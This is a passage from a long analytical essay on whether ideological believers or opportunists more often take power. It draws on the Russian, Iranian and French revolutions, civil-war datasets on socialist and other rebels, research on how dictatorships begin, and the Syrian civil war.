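After the tsar abdicated, liberals formed a provisional government in Russia, and moderate socialists joined it in May 1917. One of them, Alexander Kerensky, became its head in July. The government controlled the ministries, but the soviet in the capital, Petrograd, had more influence over the soldiers. In Order Number One, the soviet told army units to elect committees, give them control of the weapons, and obey the soviet in political matters. Brinton points out that moderate socialists promoted this order. By doing so, they weakened the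 government they were about to join.

The government continued the war with Germany. The Bolsheviks called for peace and refused to join any coalition, because Lenin held that a workers' revolution had to replace the "bourgeois" one. In July, after an armed demonstration in Petrograd failed, the government jailed Leon Trotsky, and Lenin went into hiding. But when General Lavr Kornilov sent troops towards the capital a few weeks later, Kerensky needed the soviets' help against him, and the Bolsheviks regained their freedom and standing. They then won majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets. In October a military committee of the Petrograd soviet secured the garrison and took the city with almost no bloodshed. Fighting in Moscow lasted about a week.

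Doctrine did more to decide the Russian contest of 1917 than the French one. A politician who cared only about power might well have accepted a ministry in the spring, when nobody could know that the Provisional Government would last only until autumn. The Bolsheviks' doctrine kept them out, so they escaped blame for the war. If the government had made peace early, their refusal to join would probably have left them isolated.

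The Bolsheviks were flexible when it helped them. The land decree they issued on taking power drew on the programme of the Socialist Revolutionaries. Lenin had to overcome colleagues who opposed an uprising, so doctrine alone did not determine when the Bolsheviks acted. Without armed support in Petrograd, they could not have turned their popularity into control of the state.

### Khomeini and the Iranian moderates, 1979–81

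Shapour Bakhtiar, the liberal who became the Shah's last prime minister, lost power in February 1979 when the army declared itself neutral. Ayatollah Khomeini had already chosen Mehdi Bazargan, a religious moderate, to lead a provisional government. Bazargan took over the ministries but had little control over the armed groups that had formed during the revolution. MERIP's *Bakhash Reign of the Ayatollahs* (1986), a review of a history by Shaul Bakhash, describes how a dormant network of Khomeini's followers became the core of the revolutionary organisations from 1978. Neighbourhood committees, revolutionary courts and, from May 1979, the Revolutionary Guards gave the clerics their own means of coercion.

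Bazargan resigned in November 1979, two days after students seized the American embassy. Abolhassan Bani-Sadr was elected president in January 1980 and lost office in June 1981. Kirkus Reviews reports that the hostage crisis damaged him, and that America's failed rescue attempt strengthened those who warned of foreign plots. Clerics then controlled both the central government and the local organisations.

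Historians disagree about how much Khomeini's doctrine mattered. In lectures in 1970 he had argued that a leading Islamic jurist should rule. Yet he was willing to accept the first draft of the 1979 constitution, which gave no jurist that power. Moderates insisted that an elected assembly revise the draft, but clerics won most of the seats and wrote the jurist's rule into the constitution.

Responsible Statecraft (2020) argues that Khomeini's beliefs did not drive the revolution, because his theory of government had little support even among other clerics and he had taken liberal positions in exile when it suited him. Chirot thinks Khomeini believed in his doctrine but played it down. The outcome fits Chirot's view better, because Khomeini got the kind of state he had described nine years earlier. But his doctrine, like Hitler's, favoured his own rule, so the outcome cannot show whether he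 believed in it.

Either way, the clerics needed loyal armed men to carry it out. Some scholars have wondered whether the moderates could still have won. The political scientist Sepehr Zabih called Khomeini's domination "unplanned and avoidable", but a reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that Zabih never properly analysed the aims and strength of the groups that overthrew the Shah.

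The Girondins, Kerensky and Bazargan had convictions of their own, and their respect for legal limits helped their enemies. Their defeats are therefore better evidence that scruples are a handicap than that opportunism is. The French Revolution allows a more direct comparison of ideologues and opportunists, because a man much closer to a pure opportunist took over after the believers fell.

### From Robespierre to Napoleon

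Deputies who feared that they would be next to die overthrew Robespierre on 27 July 1794. Brinton describes most of them as outwardly orthodox Jacobins with a history of war profiteering, speculation or corruption. One of them, Joseph Fouché, had directed mass executions in Lyon, and Brinton suspects he joined in the Terror to save himself. The plotters did not intend to end the Terror, but the public had had enough of it. Fouché later served as minister of police under Napoleon and, briefly, under the restored monarchy.

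The next government, the Directory, relied on soldiers and annulled elections whose results it disliked. Napoleon Bonaparte had been an officer in the king's army and then a protégé of Robespierre's brother. In 1795 he fired on a royalist crowd to protect the men who had overthrown Robespierre. In November 1799 he overthrew the Directory, and he ruled France until foreign armies defeated him in 1814.

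Napoleon seems to have been flexible about doctrine as well as tactics. According to the councillor Pierre-Louis Roederer, he boasted that he had ended a rebellion in western France by becoming a Catholic and had established himself in Egypt by becoming a Muslim. He made peace with the Pope in 1801, and in 1802 he restored slavery in French colonies where the Jacobin Convention had abolished it. He kept some of the revolution's principles, such as equality before the law among French men, so he may have had some convictions. But he gave up principles that got in his way much more readily than Robespierre had.

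The French radicals had made Napoleon's rise much easier by abolishing the monarchy, concentrating authority in Paris, and raising a mass army in which a talented captain could become a general within months. They had also killed or exiled many of the politicians who might have opposed him. Brinton argues that revolutions weaken the laws and habits that hold a society together, so rulers must rely more on force, which armies supply most efficiently. A successful general therefore has an advantage once people no longer care much about the cause. Napoleon also avoided most of the risks of starting the revolution, as one would expect of an opportunist if believers have to move first.

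### Believers who stayed in power

No Napoleon displaced the radicals in Russia or Iran, which counts against the idea that radicals generally prepare the way for an opportunist. Trotsky did think something similar had happened under Stalin, whose rule he called a Thermidor. *The Third Revolution Vol 1 (introduction)* (Institute for Social Ecology, 1996) cites his argument and warns that such sequences idealise what happened, though they contain some truth. Brinton also applied the pattern to Russia. He dated the reaction from Lenin's concessions to private trade in 1921, but then had to describe Stalin's forced industrialisation as a relapse.

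Whatever Stalin privately believed, his path to power was unlike Napoleon's. He had joined the Bolsheviks long before 1917, when membership meant prison and exile, and he rose through the party that had made the revolution. That party kept power until 1991. Robespierre, by contrast, had depended on votes in the Convention and on a Paris militia that failed to rescue him. The Bolshevik leaders had placed political commissars in the army to watch the officers, and they knew the French precedent. In the 1920s Trotsky's rivals warned that he might become a Russian Bonaparte because he had built the Red Army, and he lost control of it in 1925.

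In Iran, the clerics used the Revolutionary Guards as a counterweight to the regular army. Khomeini remained supreme leader until his death in 1989, when his follower Ali Khamenei succeeded him. *An Unforeseen Revolution*, in the Claremont Review of Books, judged that the public had lost its revolutionary fervour long ago but expected the regime to last until the founding generation was gone. In March 2026, during the American-Israeli war on Iran, Patheos' *How Did Muslim Radicals Gain Power Over Iran?* still described the country as a theocracy.

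England does not fit the French pattern either. Oliver Cromwell, a devout Puritan, helped lead the army that purged Parliament and then became the strongman himself. The monarchy returned less than two years after his death.

These cases suggest that radicals open the way to an outsider like Napoleon when they destroy old institutions without building a party or army they can control. Where they do build one, opportunists have to rise within it. In *Revolution as Tragedy*, the usual sequence of a revolution ends in gradual corruption, as rulers compromise and a secretive, repressive state prevents anyone from exposing them. An opportunist may therefore inherit a revolutionary state many years after the radicals won it.

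### Revolutions that radicals lost

Germany in 1918 looked much like Russia the year before. The monarchy had collapsed, and workers and soldiers had formed councils across the country. Friedrich Ebert, a moderate socialist, became head of government on 9 November. Germany signed an armistice two days later, whereas Kerensky had kept Russia in the war. Ebert made an agreement with the army command, and most of the councils supported moderates like him. In January 1919 his government used volunteer soldiers to crush a rising in Berlin that communists had joined. Moderates can evidently win if they end the war and are willing to use force. But the agreement left the army in the hands of officers who disliked democracy.

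In Mexico, the reformer Francisco Madero became president in 1911 after leading the revolt against the dictator Porfirio Díaz. A conservative general overthrew him, rather than the radicals Brinton's pattern would predict, and the general's men murdered him in 1913. A coalition of rebels then defeated the general and split. Emiliano Zapata, a peasant leader committed to land reform, and his ally Pancho Villa lost to more moderate commanders. One of these, Álvaro Obregón, seized power in 1920 with the help of Zapata's surviving followers and rewarded them with land. He seems to have won partly through bargaining that a rigid ideologue would find difficult. His successor, Plutarco Elías Calles, later provoked a Catholic revolt by enforcing harsh anticlerical laws, which looks more like conviction than calculation.

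A doctrine can also stop believers from taking power. In July 1936 the CNT, Spain's anarchist trade union movement, helped defeat a military rising in Barcelona and became the strongest armed force in the city. Its leaders decided against taking sole control, partly because anarchists rejected rule by any state, and they later joined governments led by other parties. *Ideology and the Revolutionary Process* (Saab, 2024) compares the anarchists with the Bolsheviks and argues that ideology shapes a group's goals, structure and tactics. Saab first suspected that the Spanish left lost the civil war because it failed to centralise its forces, but found that it had soon tried to build a centralised army and lost anyway. General Francisco Franco won in 1939 with German and Italian help. He had merged fascists and traditionalist monarchists into a single party under his leadership, despite their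 conflicting doctrines.

In 1989 moderates won in much of Eastern Europe. Communist governments in Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia gave up power through negotiation and elections, largely because the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev would not send troops to save them. The moderates faced no well-armed radical movement and had no war to fight. Romania's revolution was bloodier. Its new rulers shot the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and Ion Iliescu, a former senior Communist official, took charge and won the election that followed.

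*Revolution as Tragedy* treats peaceful change as evidence that radical outcomes are avoidable, though moderation may prove destabilising later. In 2020 Chirot thought important parts of Eastern Europe were moving towards illiberal autocracy. Still, the moderates who won in 1989 accepted elections and courts that could remove them. When moderates win in this way, usually nobody gets absolute power, so a list of absolute rulers will leave out most of their successes.

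### The choice of famous cases

Brinton deliberately picked successful revolutions, leaving out failures such as the Paris Commune of 1871, and set aside authoritarian movements of the right. He acknowledged that his four cases might not be typical. Readers who generalize from them will probably overestimate how often radicals win, because revolutions become famous partly by transforming a society, and radicals are more likely to attempt that.

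Studying only famous revolutions would make radical victories seem more common than they are if radical victories are more likely to attract attention than moderate ones. Suppose radicals win 30 of 100 revolutions and moderates win 70. If historians write famous books about 24 of the radical victories but only six of the moderate ones, radicals will have won 80% of the famous revolutions.

Studying only winners also makes it hard to say why they won. Some of the losers were disciplined too, and Brinton conceded that he could not measure why his revolutionaries succeeded where others failed. The famous cases are also not independent, since the Bolsheviks had studied the French revolution and tried to avoid its ending. Adding Iran and Mexico helps, but a historian who adds cases one at a time can still choose ones that fit the theory. To estimate how often radicals win, researchers need a list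 of contests compiled without regard to the outcome.

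## Counts of rebel victories and dictatorships

Researchers can avoid picking famous cases by listing every conflict that meets a fixed rule, such as a minimum number of deaths, and recording who won. Balcells and Kalyvas (2025), in *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars*, do this for 178 civil wars between 1944 and 2016. They ask whether rebels with a Marxist programme fought better and won more often than other rebels.

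### Socialist rebels and other rebels

Balcells and Kalyvas classify a war by its main rebel group. They count the group as revolutionary socialist if its manifesto or public declarations at the start of the war referred to Marxism, Marxism-Leninism or a socialist revolution. Socialists led the rebels in 41 of the wars. The other 137 include wars fought by separatists, Islamists, army factions and warlords, many of whom had doctrines of their own. The study therefore compares one family of doctrines with a mixture of everything else, rather than ideologues with opportunists.

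Balcells and Kalyvas expected the socialists to win more often, because parties ran their armies. A typical unit had a political commissar alongside its military commander. The groups taught their doctrine to recruits and villagers, ran courts and clinics, and redistributed land. They also belonged to an international movement that shared tactics and trained activists in places such as Cuba. Balcells and Kalyvas think the great risks of joining early helped keep out opportunists and adventurers.

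About 83% of the socialists' wars were guerrilla wars, compared with 45% of the others. At any given moment, a war against socialists was about 43% less likely to end than another war. The gap falls to about 33%, and becomes less statistically certain, after allowing for region, terrain, wealth and foreign support. Socialist wars also had roughly three times as many battle deaths, but much of that difference disappears after allowing for the wars' length and location.

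Outcomes are available for 157 of the wars, and they hardly differ:

| Outcome | Socialist rebels | Other rebels |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel victory | 10 (25%) | 28 (24%) |
| Draw | 10 (25%) | 29 (25%) |
| Government victory | 20 (50%) | 60 (51%) |

Balcells and Kalyvas call this the "Marxist paradox". Socialists led a quarter of the rebellions and a quarter of the victorious ones, 10 out of 38. Their doctrine seems not to have affected their chances of winning.

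Forty wars are too few to rule out a modest effect. If the 40 are treated as a sample, a standard calculation puts the socialists' underlying chance of winning between about 14% and 40%. The difference between socialists and other rebels could be around 15 percentage points in either direction. The figures make it unlikely that socialists were twice as likely to win as other rebels.

The list also leaves out groups that never managed to start a civil war. Balcells and Kalyvas acknowledge that most socialist groups that took up arms failed before that point. The 25% is therefore the chance that an established socialist rebellion would win, and a newly founded socialist group had a much lower chance. The same is probably true of other rebels, but nobody can compare new socialist groups with other new groups without a list of the small ones that failed.

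### Why better organisation did not bring more victories

Balcells and Kalyvas suggest that socialist rebels frightened governments into fighting harder. A rebel leader who wants a share of the diamond trade threatens a government's income, but a rebel army that intends to abolish private property, and has the organisation to do it, threatens everyone who owns land or a business. Wealthy people who would normally resist taxes may agree to pay them to fund an army, and foreign powers may send help. In Malaya, a communist insurgency in the late 1940s and early 1950s led the state to invest heavily in its police, army and tax system. Peru gave more staff and public services to districts where the Shining Path, a Maoist group, was active.

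To test this idea, Balcells and Kalyvas compared measures of state capacity, such as the ability to tax and administer, from the year before each war and the year after it. They included only wars that began before 1991 and that the rebels did not win. States that had fought socialists gained more capacity than states that had fought other rebels. This fits their explanation, which they describe as a conjecture, but the comparison covers only 40 or 52 wars, depending on the measure. It also leaves out the states that lost, so it cannot show that a stronger response saved the others.

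Socialists may also have had stronger opponents. Balcells and Kalyvas find that socialist rebels tended to fight states that were already more capable before the war. If so, equal rates of victory could hide a real advantage. Suppose that socialists win 40% of wars against weak states and 20% against strong ones, while other rebels win 30% and 10%. If three quarters of the socialists' opponents are strong, but only one quarter of the other rebels' opponents are, both groups will win 25% of their wars. In the study's statistical models, rebel type also does not predict the outcome, but the data include few socialist victories.

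A group that rejects every compromise can prolong a war it has no chance of winning, so long wars are not necessarily a sign of strength. Balcells and Kalyvas, however, treat length and deadliness as evidence of fighting ability.

If their explanation is right, the harm comes from what rebels say they want, so a cynic who preaches revolution will provoke the same response as a believer. He can avoid it by preaching something milder, which a believer is less willing to do. An extreme doctrine is also probably more useful to a contender the first time opponents encounter it. Hitler's conservative allies underestimated him, but by the 1950s governments fighting Marxists could learn from the Russian and Chinese revolutions, and their officers studied revolutionary writings to defeat the people who followed them.

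### Contests between rival rebels

A rebel group often has to defeat other rebels before it can take on the government. Balcells and Kalyvas describe three places where socialists and non-socialists competed for the same population, and the socialists came out ahead each time.

In Yugoslavia during the Second World War, the communist Partisans outgrew the Serbian royalist Chetniks. Milovan Djilas, a senior Partisan who later turned against the communist leadership, attributed their success to discipline, a clear doctrine and their work organising peasants. Britain at first supported both groups, so foreign aid does not explain why the Partisans got ahead early. In Greece, Britain also backed both the communist-led EAM and its non-communist rival EDES. EDES relied on local connections, whereas EAM built a national organisation and soon overshadowed it. In Eritrea, the Marxist EPLF and the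 more moderate ELF were similar in strength in the mid-1970s. The EPLF introduced land reform and replaced village administrations with its own committees. When the two groups fought, the EPLF drove the ELF out of the country.

These cases and the overall figures suggest that conviction helps more against rival factions than against the state. This is plausible because rival rebels cannot raise taxes to pay for a larger army, and they need the same villagers and recruits, so the better-organised group can take their supporters. A state has revenue, an army and often a foreign ally. The Greek communists defeated their rivals but lost the civil war of 1946–49 to a government with British and then American support.

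Three cases are weak evidence, however. If socialists and their rivals had been evenly matched, the socialists would still have won all three contests one time in eight. Balcells and Kalyvas also chose these cases because they stood out. The rivals were not simply opportunists, either. The Chetniks had their own cause, which they damaged by cooperating with the occupying forces, and Britain then moved its support to the Partisans. The EPLF had help from another rebel army, the Tigrayans of northern Ethiopia, in its final campaign against the ELF.

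Sri Lanka is a counterexample. In 1986 the Tamil Tigers crushed rival Tamil groups, including one more firmly Marxist than themselves. The Tigers had begun as a Marxist-Leninist group and later dropped their socialism, but they remained fiercely committed to a separate Tamil state. Their success suggests that discipline and devotion to some cause mattered more in such contests than a plan to transform society.

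Angola's Jonas Savimbi was closer to an opportunist. He started out as a left-wing revolutionary and later copied the methods of revolutionary war while taking aid from the United States and South Africa. Without a firm doctrine, he built a formidable rebel army that fought the Marxist government for most of the period from 1975 until his death in 2002, but it could not take the capital and lost the war.

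If believers have an advantage over rival rebels, it should affect which group becomes the main one in a war. The figures on outcomes would not show this advantage, because Balcells and Kalyvas classify only the main group in each war. Socialists led 37 of the 102 civil wars that began during the Cold War, or 36%. Nobody can say whether socialists made up a smaller share of all the groups competing for leadership, because many of the losing groups left few records.

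### When foreign money stopped

Many rebels had a practical reason to call themselves socialists, because the Soviet Union, China and Cuba gave weapons and training to groups that did. An opportunist would have dropped the label when it no longer brought benefits, so whether rebels kept it after foreign aid ended helps to show how many were sincere.

Balcells and Kalyvas identify 12 groups that received no help from communist powers, including the FARC in Colombia, the Shining Path and the Maoists of Nepal. Nearly all still had the disciplined organisation and close control of civilians typical of socialist rebels. The EPLF had received Soviet and Cuban help but lost it after a Marxist military government took over Ethiopia in 1974 and the Soviet Union changed sides. The EPLF kept its programme and won the war in 1991.

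The collapse of the Soviet bloc affected every socialist rebel group at about the same time. Balcells and Kalyvas cite Roger Fortuna's study of the 25 groups fighting in 1989. Of these, 44% eventually reached a peace agreement and 16% were still fighting in 2018. Just over half of those still active in 1996 openly kept their socialist identity.

This is good evidence that many of these groups did not adopt the doctrine merely to get aid. It also shows that a large minority of the surviving groups changed course once they had less to gain from the doctrine. Some may have been sincere believers who lost faith when the Soviet model failed, so the figures don't show how many had been opportunists all along. Groups that persisted may also have done so out of habit, or because their leaders feared prison.

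### Believers, paid fighters and survival

Weinstein argues that money attracts bad recruits, which implies that groups recruiting through ideas should do better in the long run. To make such claims testable, Soules (2023), in *Recruiting Rebels*, introduced a dataset on how rebel groups recruit members. It covers 232 groups active at some point between 1989 and 2011. Soules rated each group on a five-point scale, from recruiting only with pay, loot and other material rewards to recruiting only with ideological appeals.

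In a 2025 article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, he used the scale to test whether ideological recruitment led to success. The scale did not reliably predict whether a rebellion would end in a peace agreement or ceasefire, rebel victory, government victory, or a gradual end to the fighting. Each step towards ideological recruitment was associated with a rate of rebel victory about 30% higher, but the margin of error ranged from a rate about a fifth lower to one twice as high. Military strength relative to the government was a much better predictor. Each step up a separate five-point scale of strength was associated with about three times the rate of rebel victory.

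He also found a possible reason for the weak result. Groups that relied more on ideological appeals were better at mobilising people but worse at acquiring weapons, and they had less fighting capacity overall. Groups that used both kinds of appeal were less likely to suffer outright defeat than groups that used only one, but they were no more likely to win.

His models hold a group's strength constant, so they leave out any effect that ideological recruitment has by making a group stronger or weaker. The scale measures what groups offered recruits, which may not match what their leaders believed, because a cynical leader who can't afford to pay people has good reason to offer them a cause.

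Conviction may help groups survive even if it does not help them win. *Islamists and Nationalists* (2015), by the political scientists Monica Duffy Toft and Yuri Zhukov, compares the two kinds of insurgent in Russia's North Caucasus. Government coercion reduced nationalist violence more effectively than Islamist violence. Targeted operations worked better than indiscriminate force against nationalists, but not against Islamists. Toft and Zhukov attribute the difference to the nationalists' greater dependence on local people, whom the government could pressure.

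Their explanation is about networks as much as faith, since an opportunist with generous foreign backers might be just as hard to suppress. The Islamists also never came close to taking over the Russian state, and a group can survive for decades without getting any closer to power.

The 2025 test also found no reliable difference in the rate of victory between radical Islamist groups and others, though the Islamists were about half as likely to end their wars with a peace agreement. The data end in 2011, so they cover only part of the period since 2003 that Walter studied.

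### Programmatic and opportunistic victors

Most of these studies compare doctrines, but the political scientist Kai Thaler comes closer to comparing ideologues with opportunists. According to UC Santa Barbara's *When Rebels Win*, a summary of his 2025 book, he classifies rebel groups in two ways. A programmatic group wants to transform society, while an opportunistic one puts its leader's power and private wealth first. An inclusive group tries to work with the whole population, while an exclusive one serves a narrow faction.

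Thaler argues that these aims shape what rebels do after victory. Programmatic and inclusive groups build schools, courts and local offices because they need a capable state to carry out their plans. Opportunistic and exclusive groups neglect the state. According to the summary, victorious rebels built strong states in China and Rwanda but left the state weak in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Libya.

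He did much of his fieldwork in Nicaragua, Liberia and Uganda. UC Santa Barbara's *Why some rebel victories build states — and others break them* describes how he used the Sandinistas' own documents in Nicaragua and interviewed former fighters and their opponents. Few archives had survived in Liberia, so he relied more on interviews about Charles Taylor's National Patriotic Front. He found that groups with access to similar resources could develop very differently, depending on the ideas their leaders had organised them around.

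Taylor's career shows that opportunists can win. His forces fought their way into the Liberian capital, Monrovia, and he was elected president in 1997, when many Liberians feared more war if he lost. He resigned in 2003 while rebels besieged the capital. A leader who neglects the state may be too weak to stay in power after winning it.

Thaler studied only groups that won, so his cases explain how winners govern but not how likely rebels are to win. Hindsight also makes groups harder to classify, because someone who knows that a government later stole the country's money may be quicker to notice greed in its wartime behaviour. Thaler tries to avoid this by studying what groups wrote and did before they took power. He also warns that rebels who set out to build a stronger state can still become authoritarian, so a programmatic group is no safer for people who oppose its programme.

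Uganda is hard to classify. Balcells and Kalyvas describe how Museveni read revolutionary theory as a student in Dar es Salaam, visited rebel-held areas of Mozambique and wrote a thesis on revolutionary violence. He did this long before he had any realistic chance of ruling, so his early interest was probably sincere. His decades in office suggest that he also came to value power for its own sake, or at least to believe that nobody else could be trusted with it.

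### Why estimates of the victory rate differ

According to Thaler, rebels won nearly a quarter of all civil wars since 1945. *Rethinking rebel victory in civil war* (Wedgwood Young and Florea, 2025) cites other estimates of about 10%, 21% and up to a third. The estimates differ mainly because researchers define wars and victories differently.

Some datasets count a conflict as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 deaths. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which produces one of the lower estimates of how often rebels win, includes conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year. Small conflicts often end without a winner, so including them lowers the share that rebels win.

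Researchers must also decide whether to count a war that stops for a few years and then resumes as one war or several. Suppose that rebels win five of a country's 20 wars, a rate of 25%. If each of the other 15 wars dies down and flares up again twice, counting each outbreak separately gives 45 endings without a rebel victory and five with one, which lowers the rate to 10%. The choice matters for data such as the recruitment study's, in which 232 groups account for 424 separate episodes of fighting.

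The rate also varies by period. Uzonyi (2025), in *Capitals Under Siege*, gives 13% for the Cold War and 4% "today". He takes these figures from work published in 2010, so the lower one covers roughly the first fifteen years after the Cold War and excludes the Taliban's return to power in 2021 and the rebel victory in Syria in 2024.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as winning. A separatist army that gains independence has won its war without taking over the old state. Wedgwood Young and Florea argue that even victories over a central government differ in how much of a threat the old regime still poses, how much the rebels relied on foreign help, and how divided they are. In the Central African Republic, François Bozizé took power in 2003 with support from Chad and lost it ten years later to Séléka, a loose rebel coalition. Séléka's leader soon lost control of his fighters and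 resigned in January 2014. Both takeovers appear in the data as rebel victories, but neither ruler had anything like absolute power.

Many things besides doctrine also affect the result. Uzonyi found that rebels who besieged the capital were more likely to win than those who rushed it from far away or formed inside it and tried to take it over. In 2008 a strong alliance of Chadian rebels drove hundreds of kilometres to the capital and reached the presidential palace within days, but government tanks and helicopters forced them to retreat. The Taliban captured Kabul in 1996 after two years of advances and setbacks, with growing support from Pakistan. Believers may find this kind of patience easier, though Taylor also besieged his capital.

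### How dictatorships begin

Most dictators never led a rebellion. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz study how authoritarian regimes have started since 1946. They count a dictatorship as beginning when a group takes power without a reasonably fair and competitive election, or when an elected government changes the rules so that its opponents can no longer compete properly. They treat a regime as continuing while the same kind of group rules in the same way, so the Soviet Union counts as one dictatorship although it had several leaders.

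Coups began a little under half of the dictatorships in their data, more than any other cause. The others began through insurgencies, popular uprisings, foreign imposition or rule changes by people already in office. Venezuela's elected government under Hugo Chávez became a dictatorship by their definition.

The main theories of why conviction helps in civil wars are about recruiting fighters who will risk their lives for little pay. An officer planning a coup already has soldiers who obey orders and draw a salary. He needs a few well-placed colleagues and some confidence that the rest of the army will not resist. Believers have less of an advantage in a coup, and skill at bargaining matters more. If about half of dictatorships start with coups, an ideologue's skill at recruiting is irrelevant to many of the contests that produce dictators.

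A coup leader may still be an ideologue. Gamal Abdel Nasser in Egypt and Mengistu Haile Mariam in Ethiopia both came to power through the army and then tried to remake their societies. How a ruler took power is therefore a poor guide to his motives.

Bastian Herre, in *Identifying Ideologues* (2023), classifies the leaders themselves. His dataset covers nearly all countries from 1945 to 2020 and records whether each leader was on the economic left, right or centre, or had no discernible ideology. It can be used to compare rulers across regimes, including those who came to power in coups. But the labels cover only economic positions, and some of the most important doctrines are about something else. Khomeini wanted clerics to rule, and Milošević appealed to Serbian nationalism while leading a socialist party. The labels also don't show how radical a leader was, since an elected social democrat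 and a communist dictator would both be on the left.

A cynic can also adopt a left-wing or right-wing programme and carry it out as long as it keeps him in power. Leaders without a discernible ideology are more likely to be opportunists, but some may have believed strongly in a religion, a nation or a dynasty.

### Twenty revolutionary regimes

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way use a much stricter test in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022). They start from a list of 355 authoritarian regimes since 1900, which draws on data from Geddes, Wright and Frantz, and keep only those whose founders came from outside the state, overthrew the old order by force with mass support, and tried to transform society quickly. Only 20 remain, including those in Russia, Mexico, China, Cuba, Vietnam, Iran and Eritrea. Seventeen of the 20 were on the left.

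The revolutionary regimes that Levitsky and Way count make up less than 6% of the regimes on the list, which suggests that dictatorships founded by victorious revolutionaries are rare. The figure does not show how many of the other dictators were opportunists. They leave out Nazi Germany and fascist Italy because Hitler and Mussolini took office through existing institutions, and Nasser and Mengistu because both men came from inside the state. Their count is therefore a minimum for regimes with a radical programme, and a poor estimate of how many rulers believed in one.

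This count has one clear advantage over a count of manifestos, because it includes only regimes that attempted radical change after winning. Attacking landowners, churches and foreign powers is dangerous for a new government, and someone who only wanted to stay in office would usually have found an easier course. Castro's regime qualifies, but the regimes of rebels who preached revolution and then enriched themselves do not. Even radical actions do not prove belief, since confiscating property also removes rivals and pays supporters.

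Revolutionary regimes survived on average nearly three times as long as the others, and 71% of them lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19% of the rest. If 20 regimes last three times as long as the other 335, they account for about 15% of all the years of dictatorship, although they are less than 6% of the regimes. Revolutionary regimes therefore make up a larger share of the dictatorships in power at any given time than of the dictatorships established.

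Levitsky and Way argue that revolutionary regimes last because their attempts to transform society provoke wars at home or abroad, not because their leaders are sincere. These wars sometimes destroy the new regime, as in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge fell to a Vietnamese invasion. A regime that survives usually emerges with a united leadership, loyal security forces and no organised opposition left.

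Balcells and Kalyvas found something similar for governments that defeated socialist rebels. A serious threat seems to strengthen whichever side survives it. Radical aims may therefore do little to help a contender take power but a good deal to help him keep it. Opportunists have less reason to start such fights, so they avoid the danger but also miss the chance to consolidate power by surviving it.

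### Professed doctrine and actual control

These counts all rely on what observers can see, such as a manifesto, a method of recruitment, a policy or a route to office, so they mix pretenders with believers. They therefore overstate how often believers win if pretenders win more often, and understate it if pretenders win less often.

The counts also include many rulers who fell well short of absolute power because insiders, such as fellow officers or members of the government, could remove them, however harshly they treated everybody else. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders had removed about two thirds of 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

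Geddes, Wright and Frantz score regimes on how far one person controls them, using signs such as whether the leader personally controls the security services and chooses senior officials without his party's agreement. A researcher could combine these scores with Herre's labels to see whether the most dominant rulers tended to profess a doctrine, but the result would depend on a small number of people. If only 20 rulers since 1945 clearly met the definition of absolute power, reclassifying two of them from ideologues to opportunists would lower the share of ideologues by ten percentage points.

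A strong regime can also have a ruler who is easy to replace. Mexico's revolutionary regime lasted 85 years, but from the 1930s each president served only a single six-year term. The Soviet state had survived civil war, famine and a German invasion, yet in 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the party leadership voted him out.

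## Syria's civil war, where extremists, moderates and pragmatists competed

Studies of many wars compare rebels who fought different governments with different foreign backers, and following one war over time removes much of that variation. In Syria, moderates and several kinds of jihadist fought the same government, recruited from the same Sunni Arab population, and sought help from many of the same foreign states and donors. If they fared differently, doctrine is a more plausible reason than it would be in a comparison of rebels in Peru and Chechnya. Conditions still differed, because doctrine affected who would help each group. The United States armed some moderates and bombed al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, while some private donors in the Gulf preferred Islamists.

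### The decline of the Free Syrian Army

Protests against President Bashar al-Assad began in March 2011, and his forces fired on the crowds. In July, officers who had deserted announced the formation of the Free Syrian Army (FSA). Hundreds of local units took the name, but they never had a single command that could supply and discipline them. Foreign governments and private donors often paid commanders directly, so a commander who ignored his superiors could still feed and arm his men.

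Walter quotes an opposition leader who admitted that many FSA commanders lacked discipline. He thought every Syrian wanted to know whether the opposition would bring chaos or order. In December 2013 a rival Islamist alliance seized FSA warehouses near the Turkish border, and the United States and Britain suspended non-lethal aid to northern Syria. Jabhat al-Nusra then drove two American-backed groups out of the north-west in late 2014 and early 2015. The United States ended its covert programme to arm rebels in 2017. Turkey gathered many of the remaining units into a new coalition, the Syrian National Army (SNA).

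The FSA's decline is weak evidence that moderate convictions are a handicap. Its units included democrats, Islamists, army officers and local strongmen, who agreed on little except removing Assad. They lost ground mainly because nobody controlled them all. A moderate movement need not have many separate funders, but foreign governments were more willing to fund moderates, and their money helped keep the units divided.

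### Islamic State's rise and defeat

Nusra announced itself in early 2012 by claiming suicide bombings in Damascus and Aleppo. Its Syrian leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, then known as Abu Muhammad al-Jolani, had joined the insurgency in Iraq and risen in the group that became Islamic State. Most historians say this group founded Nusra as its Syrian branch. The researchers Patrick Haenni and Jérôme Drevon argue instead that al-Sharaa initiated it himself, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*.

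Recruits could have chosen slightly less extreme Islamists, such as Ahrar al-Sham. Walter thinks many preferred the jihadists because they had organised earlier, had a devoted network abroad, and were quicker to attack the government effectively. If she is right, the jihadists' head start attracted recruits as well as their doctrine.

In 2013 the Iraqi group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, declared that Nusra belonged to him. Al-Sharaa rejected the claim and swore allegiance to al-Qaeda. The two groups had a common origin and similar doctrines, but Nusra usually worked with other rebels, while Islamic State demanded their obedience. Schwab, in *Armed Group Constellations in Multiparty Civil Wars*, describes Islamic State's cooperation with other Islamists as fragile because their goals and ideologies only partly overlapped. It collapsed into lasting hostility in 2014.

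Islamic State seemed to do well without allies at first. It took the Syrian city of Raqqa in January 2014 and the Iraqi city of Mosul in June, and Baghdadi then proclaimed himself caliph, the ruler of all Muslims. In August it massacred Yazidis, a religious minority, advanced towards the capital of Iraqi Kurdistan, and began to publish films of its men beheading Western hostages. The United States started bombing the group in Iraq that month and in Syria in September, and dozens of countries joined the US-led coalition.

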